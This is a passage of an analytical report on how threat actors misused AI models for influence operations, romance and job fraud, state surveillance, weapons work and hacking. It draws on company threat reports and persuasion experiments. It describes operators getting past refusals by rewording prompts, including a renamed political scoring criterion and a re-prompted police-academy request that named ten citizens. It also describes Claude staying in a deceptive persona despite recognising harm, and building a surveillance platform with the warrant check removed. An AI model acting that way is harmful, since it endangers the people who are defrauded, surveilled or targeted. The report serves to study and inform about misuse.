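| Content for the Russian network Rybar | February 2026 | High Three | Large X and Telegram accounts | OpenAI |
| Chinese campaigns on AI and tariffs | June 2026 | One | X | OpenAI |
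| Fake research institute from Russia | August 2026 | Low Three | Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | OpenAI |
| Kenyan tweets | September 2026 | One | One platform | Anthropic |
| French network of false news sites | September 2026 | Two | Its own sites and X accounts | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform | September 2026 | Two | Its own accounts | Anthropic |
| Iranian opposition network | September 2026 | Two | Its own media and accounts | Anthropic |
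| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | September 2026 | Three | Sympathetic channels on Iranian platforms | Anthropic |
| False Bangladeshi news | September 2026 | Three | Video channels on several platforms | Anthropic |
| Campaign for the United Arab Emirates | September 2026 | Three | Several social media platforms | Anthropic |
| Radio operation in the Central African Republic | September 2026 | Four | National radio audience | Anthropic |
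| Russian group in Latin America | October 2026 | Five | Public response from a politician | Bot Mutiny |

The two companies may apply the scale slightly differently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. OpenAI used Category Two for a case with activity on several platforms but little sign that real people had shared the content. A one-point difference between the companies' ratings therefore means little. Anthropic gave no rating to its ninth case, in which Russian state media staff used Claude as a sub-editor.

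OpenAI also gave no rating to China's "cyber special operations", the large police-linked effort whose status reports a user had ChatGPT edit. By the user's own figures, one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (under 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. The campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did even worse. By late November 2025, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had reached ten views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views.

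### Seventy news sites and one radio station

Anthropic's largest case by output was GTG-54002, which it traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. In mid-2025, the agency registered domains for about 70 fake local news sites within ten weeks. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others by legitimate journalists to suit a particular country and political position. It sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, or added politics to a story that had none. Claude returned each article in a fixed format, ready to publish, with links to help the site rank in search engines.

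The agency published the articles under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the posts. On 11 September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another.

The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. Anthropic suspected that at least one client had a stake in the Congolese conflict, because 318 of the articles covered Congo and generally took its government's side. But that was less than 4 per cent of the output, and Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for it.

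GTG-04001, in the Central African Republic, was a much smaller operation with a much better outlet. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to write scripts and posts that favoured Russia and attacked France. The material went out daily on Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. The Russian mercenary group Wagner created and funded the station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Telegram channels and local news outlets then spread the material further. Anthropic linked the operator to a branch of Wagner's influence business that Russian foreign intelligence reportedly took over in 2023.

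The model did much the same writing for the French agency and the Russian operator, but the operator had a transmitter and existing listeners, which the agency's 70 websites could not match. But Category Four means only that the station carried the material. Anthropic gives no figures on how many people heard it or what they thought of it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reached a similar view in May 2026. Operators had asked Gemini for articles, images and code, but Google had not found the resulting content in circulation, and none of these attempts had created "breakthrough capabilities". Google did find that Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, had made real journalists appear to say false things, probably by cloning their voices. The campaign had been copying the branding of news organisations for years, so this improved on an existing tactic.

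### Is distribution the bottleneck?

If propagandists never lacked text, making it easier to produce would not gain them many readers. The best evidence comes from Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. A user linked to Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed, but wording is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 to one.

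Even before AI, propagandists could avoid writing text by copying it. The fake research institute that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 filled its website this way. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to advertise the site on social media.

The Category Five operation fits this explanation too. Its operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles. A Peruvian outlet covered one event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland. The operation drew this attention mostly through a forged email and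 an old grievance. The group also ran a fake research centre, and Antoniuk reported that unwitting local employees seem to have written much of the material it published.

An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time is harder to explain this way, because good writing can get an operation the distribution it lacks when an editor controls access to readers. The operation used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles by seven invented authors, and small outlets around the world published almost 100 of them. Darren Linvill, who studies online propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. Some placements were easy because anyone can post in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site that carried one of the authors. But Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by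 four of the invented authors.

### What happens when somebody is listening

Experiments can test the other half of the explanation, that models persuade well once they have a listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. For comparison, other participants chatted about something non-political.

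The AI models moved opinion by about 14 points relative to that comparison group. Ordinary people moved it by about 5 points and elite competitive debaters by about 8, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance, and could win cash prizes. The models' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited a model to human reply length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims.

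In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence. But among people from the policy experiments who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These participants had agreed to sit and talk. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who had not agreed to talk about politics. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to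 everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote, the covert argument shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

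Part of the problem was that 40 per cent of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a topic that touches on work and money, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and added features that steered them towards economics. The covert chatbot also made users slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to keep using it.

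But delivery cannot explain the whole gap. The estimated effect on people who did receive the covert arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people who had more of these conversations did not change their views more. The covert passages totaled about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. A short aside in a conversation about something else persuades weakly, and a stranger's tweet probably does no better. So an operation needs people's sustained attention as well as access to them, and fake accounts rarely get that attention.

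Neither experiment tested fake accounts, so applying the results to propaganda takes some guesswork. Velez and colleagues tested a scenario in which a chatbot company secretly pushes its own users towards a view, and such a company has far better access to people than any troll farm does.

The closest real case to the personal persuasion that developers feared is an operation Anthropic calls GTG-84006. Anthropic linked its operators to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. They had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate the activist's style, and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two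 for its spread across platforms, which does not measure whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

### Weak models, early bans or poor measurement

In the experiments, the models were more persuasive than professionals, so a lack of persuasive ability doesn't explain the low engagement. Operators mostly used the models for tasks that gave them no opportunity to persuade anyone.

Another explanation, from Anthropic, is that it often sees an operation while the operators are still building it. It says it stopped several before they could find an audience. That is plausible for the Malaysian platform, whose false news site dated only from May 2026. It is less convincing for the French network, which had time to publish almost 9,000 articles. It does not apply to China's cyber special operations, which relied heavily on Chinese models that OpenAI could not switch off and included some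 activity going back to 2023. Social media companies did remove accounts, however. The anti-Takaichi campaign lost almost 200 in its first few days, according to the user's reports.

Measurement is a more serious problem. Investigators usually find a model's text online by looking for close matches, so they can miss anything an operator rewrote, read aloud or sent privately. Anthropic could not identify all the channels that published the Bangladeshi videos. Follower counts, by contrast, can overstate the audience. OpenAI warned that one account with 17,000 followers showed signs of having had a previous owner, so its followers might have had no interest in the operation. Likes and comments can miss readers, since people who found one of the French network's articles through a search engine could have read it without leaving either.

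The Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads, which is the wrong measure when the target is one person. China's operators spread a false obituary of one dissident and created dozens of accounts that imitated another. The user who had ChatGPT edit the reports claimed that some critics had become less active or given up. OpenAI could not verify these claims but thought they "should not be taken lightly".

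Better measurement would therefore probably find more harm to individuals. It is less likely to find a large undetected audience for the mass campaigns, because the operators' own figures for China's posts were poor even though they had an incentive to make them look good.

### Staff, clients and stored instructions

The content praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, or praised one politician and smeared another, as propagandists had done for years without AI. The administrative work was less predictable. OpenAI's 2023 framework had compared a persuasive model to a large, cheap workforce, but the operator in Bangui used Claude to help manage human employees. Claude wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It also drafted a three-strike dismissal process and criteria for scoring employees' articles. The operator scored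 the articles, then asked Claude to recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. Claude objected to the political element in the scoring, so the operator gave that element a neutral name and continued.

Iranian state-aligned institutions used Claude for similar work at a higher level, including campaign plans, operating manuals and documents for a ministry. Anthropic thinks they would have needed a fully staffed office to do this without Claude. This saving in labor may be the largest that AI offers an influence operation, and a scale based on audience size does not measure it.

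The sale of influence operations was easier to foresee. Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023 that AI would favour firms that sell propaganda for hire. Developers' thresholds, however, concerned how persuasive a model was and did not mention such firms. The French agency promoted different politics to different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying. The Kenyan operator used the same template for government ministers and retail brands. The Turkish company sold its platform as "military-grade" and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

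Stored instructions appeared in few forecasts, partly because early chatbots could not use them well. In hundreds of sessions, an operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates used the same master file to give Claude the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. The operation included about 300 fake influencer accounts and ghostwritten testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic writes in its overview of the nine cases that a speaker delivered ghostwritten testimony at a live session, but in its account of this case it says it could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

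The Iranian opposition network went further and shared a single AI agent among its members. The agent's memory held approved sources, banned words and the movement's founding doctrine, so it could keep producing material without someone directing each session. People who share a file like this can produce consistent propaganda without coordinating or even knowing one another. The file also makes a ban less effective, because the instructions are only text, and the operator can presumably give them to another model after the company closes the account.

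## Fraud, surveillance and weapons procurement: harms left to usage policies

A scam that reaches only 200 people can be lucrative if a few of them send money, whereas an influence operation with that reach has failed. A model used for fraud can also hold a long private conversation with a person who wants to talk, which fake social media accounts rarely get to do. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no capability thresholds for surveillance, conventional weapons or fraud as such. They leave these harms to their usage policies, so the main defences are refusals by the model and bans on customers whom investigators catch.

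### From first contact to payment

OpenAI's investigators divide a scam into three stages, called the ping, the zing and the sting. Scammers first contact the target, then arouse attraction, greed or fear, and finally take the money.

The scam OpenAI named "Date Bait", which targeted Indonesian men, shows how much of a fraud a criminal business can organise around a model. The scammers, very likely in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write ads for an escort service called Klub Romantis and paid to show them to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Anyone who clicked met a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and sent him to Telegram. There, human scammers and automated replies continued the flirtation and steered him to a fake dating platform, where invented clients kept winning prizes for completing "missions". A "mentor"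 then pressed him to complete his own missions, which required increasingly large payments, such as buying a VIP card, supporting a chosen woman in a competition or paying a hotel deposit.

The scammers called the final demand the "kill". ChatGPT wrote them daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and an estimated kill value. One victim received a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data-processing error. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200.) Once a man had sent as much as he could, the scammers blocked him and marked the case closed.

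Operation "False Witness" targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms, advertised help recovering the losses, and impersonated real attorneys and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They claimed that the International Criminal Court supervised their work and promised to charge nothing until the client had the money back, but then asked for a 15 per cent service fee, a deposit to activate an account, or a consultation fee. They used ChatGPT to produce fake bar association cards and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help elsewhere. The FBI has warned the public about this scam and said that it particularly targets elderly people. Most fraud cases in the misuse reports are less well confirmed, because OpenAI usually knows about losses only from what scammers typed.

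Scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate and to write in other languages. In the romance scam that OpenAI described in February 2025, they replied to posts about golf by men over 40, many in medical professions, and then used the model to translate the conversations between Chinese and Japanese or English. Another group, described in OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), invited targets to a WhatsApp chat in which half a dozen keen investors seemed to be comparing notes. The scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in a single block. The job offers that OpenAI (2025) traced to Cambodia promised high pay for liking social media posts. They came in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole, and few scam centres could have hired fluent writers of all six languages.

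None of these tricks is new, and many of the attempts failed. In the golf scam, some targets told the scammer they had recognised the fraud. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters in October 2025 that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" across all its cases, according to Scripps News.

Loss figures also leave out some victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the network in the Poipet area used ChatGPT to advertise "chatter" jobs with free flights and visas. Its users then kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances, but some of the people typing the scam messages were probably there against their will.

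### Remote jobs under false names

North Korea has IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and uses their salaries to help pay for its weapons programmes. The fraud earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to FBI assessments quoted in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

Anthropic divides the scheme into four phases. First, Claude helped the workers invent a person with a degree, a career and a portfolio of projects. Next, it tailored applications to particular vacancies and helped with interviews, including live coding tests. In the third phase, the workers did the job, and about 80 per cent of their use of Claude looked like ordinary work for an employer. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61 per cent of all activity, and preparing for interviews only 10 per cent. In the fourth, their earnings went to the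 regime.

OpenAI saw more of how the job fraud was organised. The operators it banned in February 2025 had invented referees for fictitious applicants. They had also used ChatGPT to write cover stories explaining why workers avoided video calls or logged in from the wrong country. By June, OpenAI had found a core group that was automating résumé writing and apparently hiring contractors, some of them in Africa, to apply for jobs. The group also recruited people in North America to receive company laptops and keep them running so that others could use them from abroad. OpenAI thought the behaviour matched North Korean schemes but could not determine anyone's nationality or how many applicants got jobs.

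Anthropic's most important claim is that these North Korean workers do not appear able to write code, fix faults or communicate professionally without Claude. North Korea used to train such workers for years at its best universities, which limited how many it could send out. If a model can replace that training, the limit disappears. In biology, safety frameworks treat the same change, in which people without expertise can do expert work, as a reason for stronger safeguards.

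The evidence for this claim is suggestive but limited. Anthropic infers the lack of skill from the questions people asked, such as how to use Outlook or what a piece of code meant. But competent programmers also give routine work to a good model, and may ask it about things outside their speciality. Workers who need little help would rarely appear in Claude's records. Anthropic also thinks each operator can now hold several jobs at once, which is plausible, but it gives no count.

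### A dating network with 4,700 invented people

In August 2025, Anthropic described a Telegram bot that gave romance scammers access to several models and advertised Claude as the one with "high EQ". The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, but a human scammer still had to request and send each message. By April 2026, an app studio in China, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, was using the model to carry on most of the conversation. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps for American users and advertised them as fully human, but Claude played about three in four of the people in the feed.

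Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these AI personas, at least 25,000 users who talked to them, and roughly 2.36 million messages. This gives the following averages:

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per user, two weeks | 2.36 million ÷ 25,000 | At most about 94 |
| Messages per user, per day | 94 ÷ 14 | At most about 7 |
| Messages per persona, per day | 2.36 million ÷ 4,700 ÷ 14 | At most about 36 |
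| Messages across the network, per day | 2.36 million ÷ 14 | About 169,000 |

The first three results are upper limits because the counts of users and personas are minimums. Users probably varied widely around these figures, with many leaving after a few messages and some staying for hundreds.

A human pretending to be one person could easily send 36 messages a day, but a human workforce would have struggled with the total. Someone sending a message every minute for eight hours would send 480 a day, so the studio would have needed about 350 such workers every day, all able to flirt in English. This is close to the large, cheap workforce OpenAI had foreseen in 2023.

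The studio still paid some real people to take live video calls and follow users back on social media, which Claude could not do. This convinced doubtful users that the app was genuine. When these workers chatted, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and they tapped one. Their main role was to make the bots believable, whereas in "Date Bait" humans had done most of the persuading and a bot had handled the initial contact.

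Once users ran out their allowance of messages and matches, they paid for more with in-app coins. The studio's software invented likes and visitors to keep them interested, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. Anthropic does not estimate how much users spent.

Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app. Such apps are legitimate if users know they are talking to a machine. This one was fraudulent because users believed they were talking to real people and paid for each further message on that basis. The false advertising was in the app store and the charges were in the app, so neither appeared in the conversation. The instructions did forbid the personas to admit they were automated, but a legitimate role-play app might do the same to keep up a fiction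 its users have chosen.

Claude was still at fault in a small number of the sampled exchanges, where it recognised in its reasoning that the conversation was harmful but stayed in character. In some of these, users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. But a safety classifier could not have recognised the fraud itself without information from outside the chat, such as the app's advertising or the number of personas one customer was running.

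### People who ask ChatGPT about a scam

Models also help people targeted by scammers. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. For every scam operation described in that report, OpenAI had seen ChatGPT help someone correctly recognise the scam. It estimated that ChatGPT was used to identify scams "up to three times more often" than to carry them out.

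OpenAI did not explain how it made this estimate, and it gave only an upper limit of three. It can only have counted the scammers it recognised. The ratio also compares interactions, according to a public talk by Jack Stubbs of OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, and interactions are a poor guide to money or victims. A scammer may need only one request to write a text message that goes to thousands of phones, while a recipient who asks ChatGPT about it protects only one bank account and was already suspicious. The estimate is good evidence that many people use ChatGPT for protection, but it cannot show whether the model prevents more fraud than it enables.

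### Surveillance: from sales pitch to working system

In OpenAI's early surveillance cases, people mostly used ChatGPT for paperwork. In a February 2025 case that OpenAI named "Peer Review", a group that probably operated from China had ChatGPT write what looked like sales pitches for a tool that monitored social media. The tool was supposed to read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, find calls for protests about human rights in China, and alert the Chinese authorities. The operators claimed that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents who watched protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, but OpenAI could not verify this. One operator also had ChatGPT correct the tool's code. The code mostly named a small version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, as the system that would do the analysis, so OpenAI could see the sales pitches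 and the code corrections but not the surveillance itself.

The cases OpenAI published that October were similar. A user probably linked to a government body asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. The user did not ask ChatGPT to build it. Other users asked who funded an X account critical of China or who had organised a petition in Mongolia, and received only public information. OpenAI described all this as use by individuals, with no sign that institutions had adopted its models on a large scale.

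Anthropic's cases from the first seven months of 2026 involve institutions. In one cluster of accounts, a Chinese municipal police unit used Claude as an agent to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then turned the routine into a staff manual. The bureau also asked about the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Another Chinese operator had Claude compile files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, each with a section on leverage officials could use against the person. Anthropic thinks one operator was doing the work of a team of analysts.

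In one case, an operator aligned with the Chinese government sought informants close to the units of Uyghurs who had joined the new Syrian army. Separate software collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, and Claude turned them into profiles that recorded who was short of money, separated from family or disillusioned. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages to potential informants in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played the role of an expert checking whether the deception was convincing. Claude declined requests to help with covert interrogation and to create fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic reports offers of payment but no confirmed recruits.

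Other customers mainly needed help with engineering. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies used Claude to extend a central case-management system that held people's beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets, which produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool and collected users' identities. Claude refused requests that openly mentioned profiling or propaganda, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many requests for the software itself.

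The largest system was in Mali. A consultant in Bamako, apparently working alone for the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform called Lakana 360. It covered all three national mobile operators, with about 25 million SIM cards between them, and collected call records, text messages and voice calls. It could recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag users of encryption, and infer that people were meeting in secret. It could also use a language model to write an intelligence file for any phone number. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from this feature, although Malian law requires a court order for some of the records. The finished platform runs on local models inside Mali, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped further development with Claude but not the surveillance.

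In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected states to use AI to analyse the data they collect on citizens, and the Chinese cases fit that forecast closely. In the Malian and Iranian cases, the model built the collection system and was no longer needed once the system worked, a use the forecast gave less weight. Many of the requests behind such a system, such as designing a database or repairing a browser extension, fall into what OpenAI calls the gray zone.

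Refusals protected people unevenly, even when the purpose of a request was clear. A student at a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning, close monitoring and interception before they could petition the authorities. Safety frameworks are concerned with harm on a much larger scale, but the consequences for each of these ten people could be serious.

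### Weapons: purchasing, intelligence and software

Rockets, drones and their parts fall outside the companies' weapons thresholds, even though Anthropic found people working on all of them in 2026.

A self-described purchasing manager at a design bureau in Moscow, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-27006, used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses, including German magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers for use in space, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude found intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, drafted enquiries that hid the buyer's identity, and worked out what each route would cost. Browser agents collected prices for about 40 items per tender. In briefings to the bureau's director, the manager openly described the arrangement as a way round European trade controls.

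Requests for prices and lists of suppliers also fall into the gray zone, but here the incriminating briefings passed through Claude, unlike the evidence in the dating network case. The military purpose is less certain. The manager said the sensors were for civilian biomedical work, and another contract was to build a hospital for a National Guard unit. Anthropic could link only some of the orders to the Russian government or defence industry. It mentions an order that the manager described as already shipped, but gives no total for what reached Russia.

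In the other case, GTG-17003, a defence writer in China with a team of three studied foreign directed-energy weapons, which use microwaves or other radiation to disable targets such as drones. Within days of one such weapon being publicly disclosed, the writer was using Claude to identify its microwave device and the supplier, with the aim of copying the weapon and finding countermeasures. Claude compared the likely devices, traced who owned the suppliers and drafted briefings for senior officials, including a 23-page report on a foreign military's programmes. All the material came from open or commercial sources, so Claude saved analysts' time but revealed no secrets. In a more immediately dangerous use of public data, an Iranian user drew on ship signals, satellite imagery and photo captions to compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces.

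Anthropic also found four cases of weapons development. A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to write guidance software for a rocket. A test firing apparently failed, and the cell returned to Claude within hours to find out why. A group of Russian freelancers wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. In China, one user drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and another built software that ranked air defences for attack, with 12 targets in Taiwan as its default scenario.

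Anthropic says that the actors in these four cases already had the relevant expertise and hardware. Claude therefore saved them labour rather than enabling beginners to engineer weapons. That is a reason to rank these cases below helping a novice with a pathogen, but it is not fully reassuring, since the Yemeni cell was also working on a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and tests of how well its models can locate people from fragments of information and engineer drones that hit moving targets. Its safety framework still does not say what test result would require stronger safeguards.

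### Can small harms add up to a severe one?

In its October 2025 misuse report, OpenAI listed scams among the activities that "may result in society-scale harms", but the safety framework it had published six months earlier does not track fraud. These positions are compatible only because the framework's criteria are narrower than the ordinary meaning of harm to society.

On the available figures, fraud losses are far below the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe. Stubbs put reported scam losses in the United States at $12 billion in a year. Even if AI had caused all of those losses, they would be about 6 per cent of $200 billion, the low end of OpenAI's threshold. A network that takes $5,000 a day, in line with what the "Date Bait" scammers suggested, earns about $1.8 million a year, so reaching $200 billion would take roughly 110,000 networks of that size.

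The count should also include only the losses that AI added. If AI made fraud 10 per cent more profitable, a figure chosen purely for illustration, it would account for about $1.1 billion of the $12 billion. That is close to the $1 billion in OpenAI's legal-compliance framework, but that figure applies to a single incident, not a year of unconnected thefts. Reported losses do understate the damage, since they cover one country and many victims never come forward. They also leave out deaths. Stubbs mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images.

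A better argument than the arithmetic for leaving fraud to usage policies is that its dangerous capabilities are fluent translation and friendly conversation, which a company cannot withhold from scammers without withholding them from everyone. Fraud also leaves time to respond, whereas a pandemic may not.

But this argument holds only if somebody is tracking total losses, and under a usage policy it is not clear who that is. Investigators ban one network at a time and can count each ban as a success while overall losses rise. Even a thousand medium-sized cases would lead only to bans, not to a decision about the model. Companies could instead estimate losses across all the cases they and the police find in a year, and set a threshold above which they must, for example, check new customers more strictly. The estimates would be rough, but a trigger based on observed harm would suit fraud better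 than a test of what a model can do.

The frameworks' decision to leave surveillance to usage policies is harder to defend. The Malian platform, Lakana 360, alone covers most of the country's phones, so its harm does not depend on adding up many small operations. A company also cannot correct the problem afterwards, since the ban left the platform running. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented how Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and activists. Anthropic does not connect any particular arrest to Lakana 360, but security services with that record now have the means to find almost anyone with a phone.

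A single consultant building a national interception system is fair evidence that AI has changed who can cause this harm, which would make the harm new under OpenAI's tests. But AI may only have made such systems cheaper, since a government with enough money could already buy surveillance software. Anthropic's reports include a probable commercial vendor, apparently Israeli-Singaporean, that used Claude to develop a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf.

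A threshold for surveillance would also be hard to define. The consultant mostly needed good software engineering, and a test for that would flag every strong coding model. Stronger safeguards would have to depend on the customer and the project, with checks before a model helps build anything that intercepts communications. In Mali, those checks would have been needed while Claude was still writing the software.

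## AI as an assistant to hackers

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have dedicated capability thresholds for hacking, but not for fraud or surveillance. These thresholds concern models that can carry out much of an attack themselves. The hackers in the early misuse reports instead asked models questions, copied the answers and broke in themselves. That began to change in the summer of 2025, when a criminal had a coding agent work inside victims' networks and investigators found malware that sent requests to a model while it ran.

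### Where models help in a break-in

Most intrusions go through the same stages. Attackers research a target to learn who works there, what software it uses and which known flaws it hasn't fixed. They build or adapt malware and write phishing messages, which trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Once inside, they collect more passwords and move towards the most valuable machines. Finally, they copy data out, sort it, and use it for spying, sale or extortion. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, groups these activities into 14 tactics.

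Target research is the easiest use to connect with a real attack. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an unidentified group that used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account details. Soon afterwards, the group sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to collect job roles and salaries at defence and security companies. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to get a reply.

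Hackers also use models to write messages to their targets. Chinese-language operators whom OpenAI banned in 2025 used ChatGPT to draft polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese from invented academics and industry contacts. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. They paid close attention to tone and regional wording but left implausible contact details in the signatures.

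Much of hackers' remaining AI use is coding and debugging, which sometimes exposes the attacker. One Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and its encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used these details to disrupt the campaign.

Fewer of the early cases involve help with the later stages, though Anthropic found some. A member of a Russian-speaking criminal forum used Claude to sort data that malware had stolen from people's browsers, and built profiles of the victims from the websites they visited. Over nine months, a Chinese hacker used Claude for 12 of the 14 tactics in a campaign against Vietnam, including to plan how to move through networks. The hacker appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers and government databases. The hacker ran the operation and used Claude as an adviser and programmer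 throughout.

### The first findings, from 2024 to 2025

The first public cases came from the joint investigation of February 2024. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) described five state-linked groups by its own code names:

- Forest Blizzard, from Russian military intelligence, researched satellite communications and radar, and asked for help with basic scripts.
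- Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for experts on the country, asked about publicly known software flaws and drafted phishing messages.
- Crimson Sandstorm, from Iran, wrote phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built.
- Charcoal Typhoon, from China, researched companies and security tools, and worked on scripts and translations.
- Salmon Typhoon, also from China, used the models much like a search engine. When it asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused.

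Microsoft concluded that the groups were treating AI as "another productivity tool." It had found no significant attacks that used the models it was monitoring. The cases were also consistent with an earlier forecast. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reported that outside security experts had tested GPT-4 and found that it offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond existing tools.

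But the companies' search method was very unlikely to find novices. Microsoft started from the servers and accounts of groups it already tracked, then passed these leads to OpenAI. These groups were experienced, so the results show how professionals used early chatbots but provide little evidence about beginners.

Google looked at a larger set of attackers and reached a similar conclusion in January 2025. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini without discovering new techniques. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described attempts to defeat the model's safeguards as basic and reliant on publicly available prompts. Computer Weekly quoted Google's judgement that AI was useful to attackers but "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed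 to be". Google compared AI's role for skilled attackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that security testers and criminals already used.

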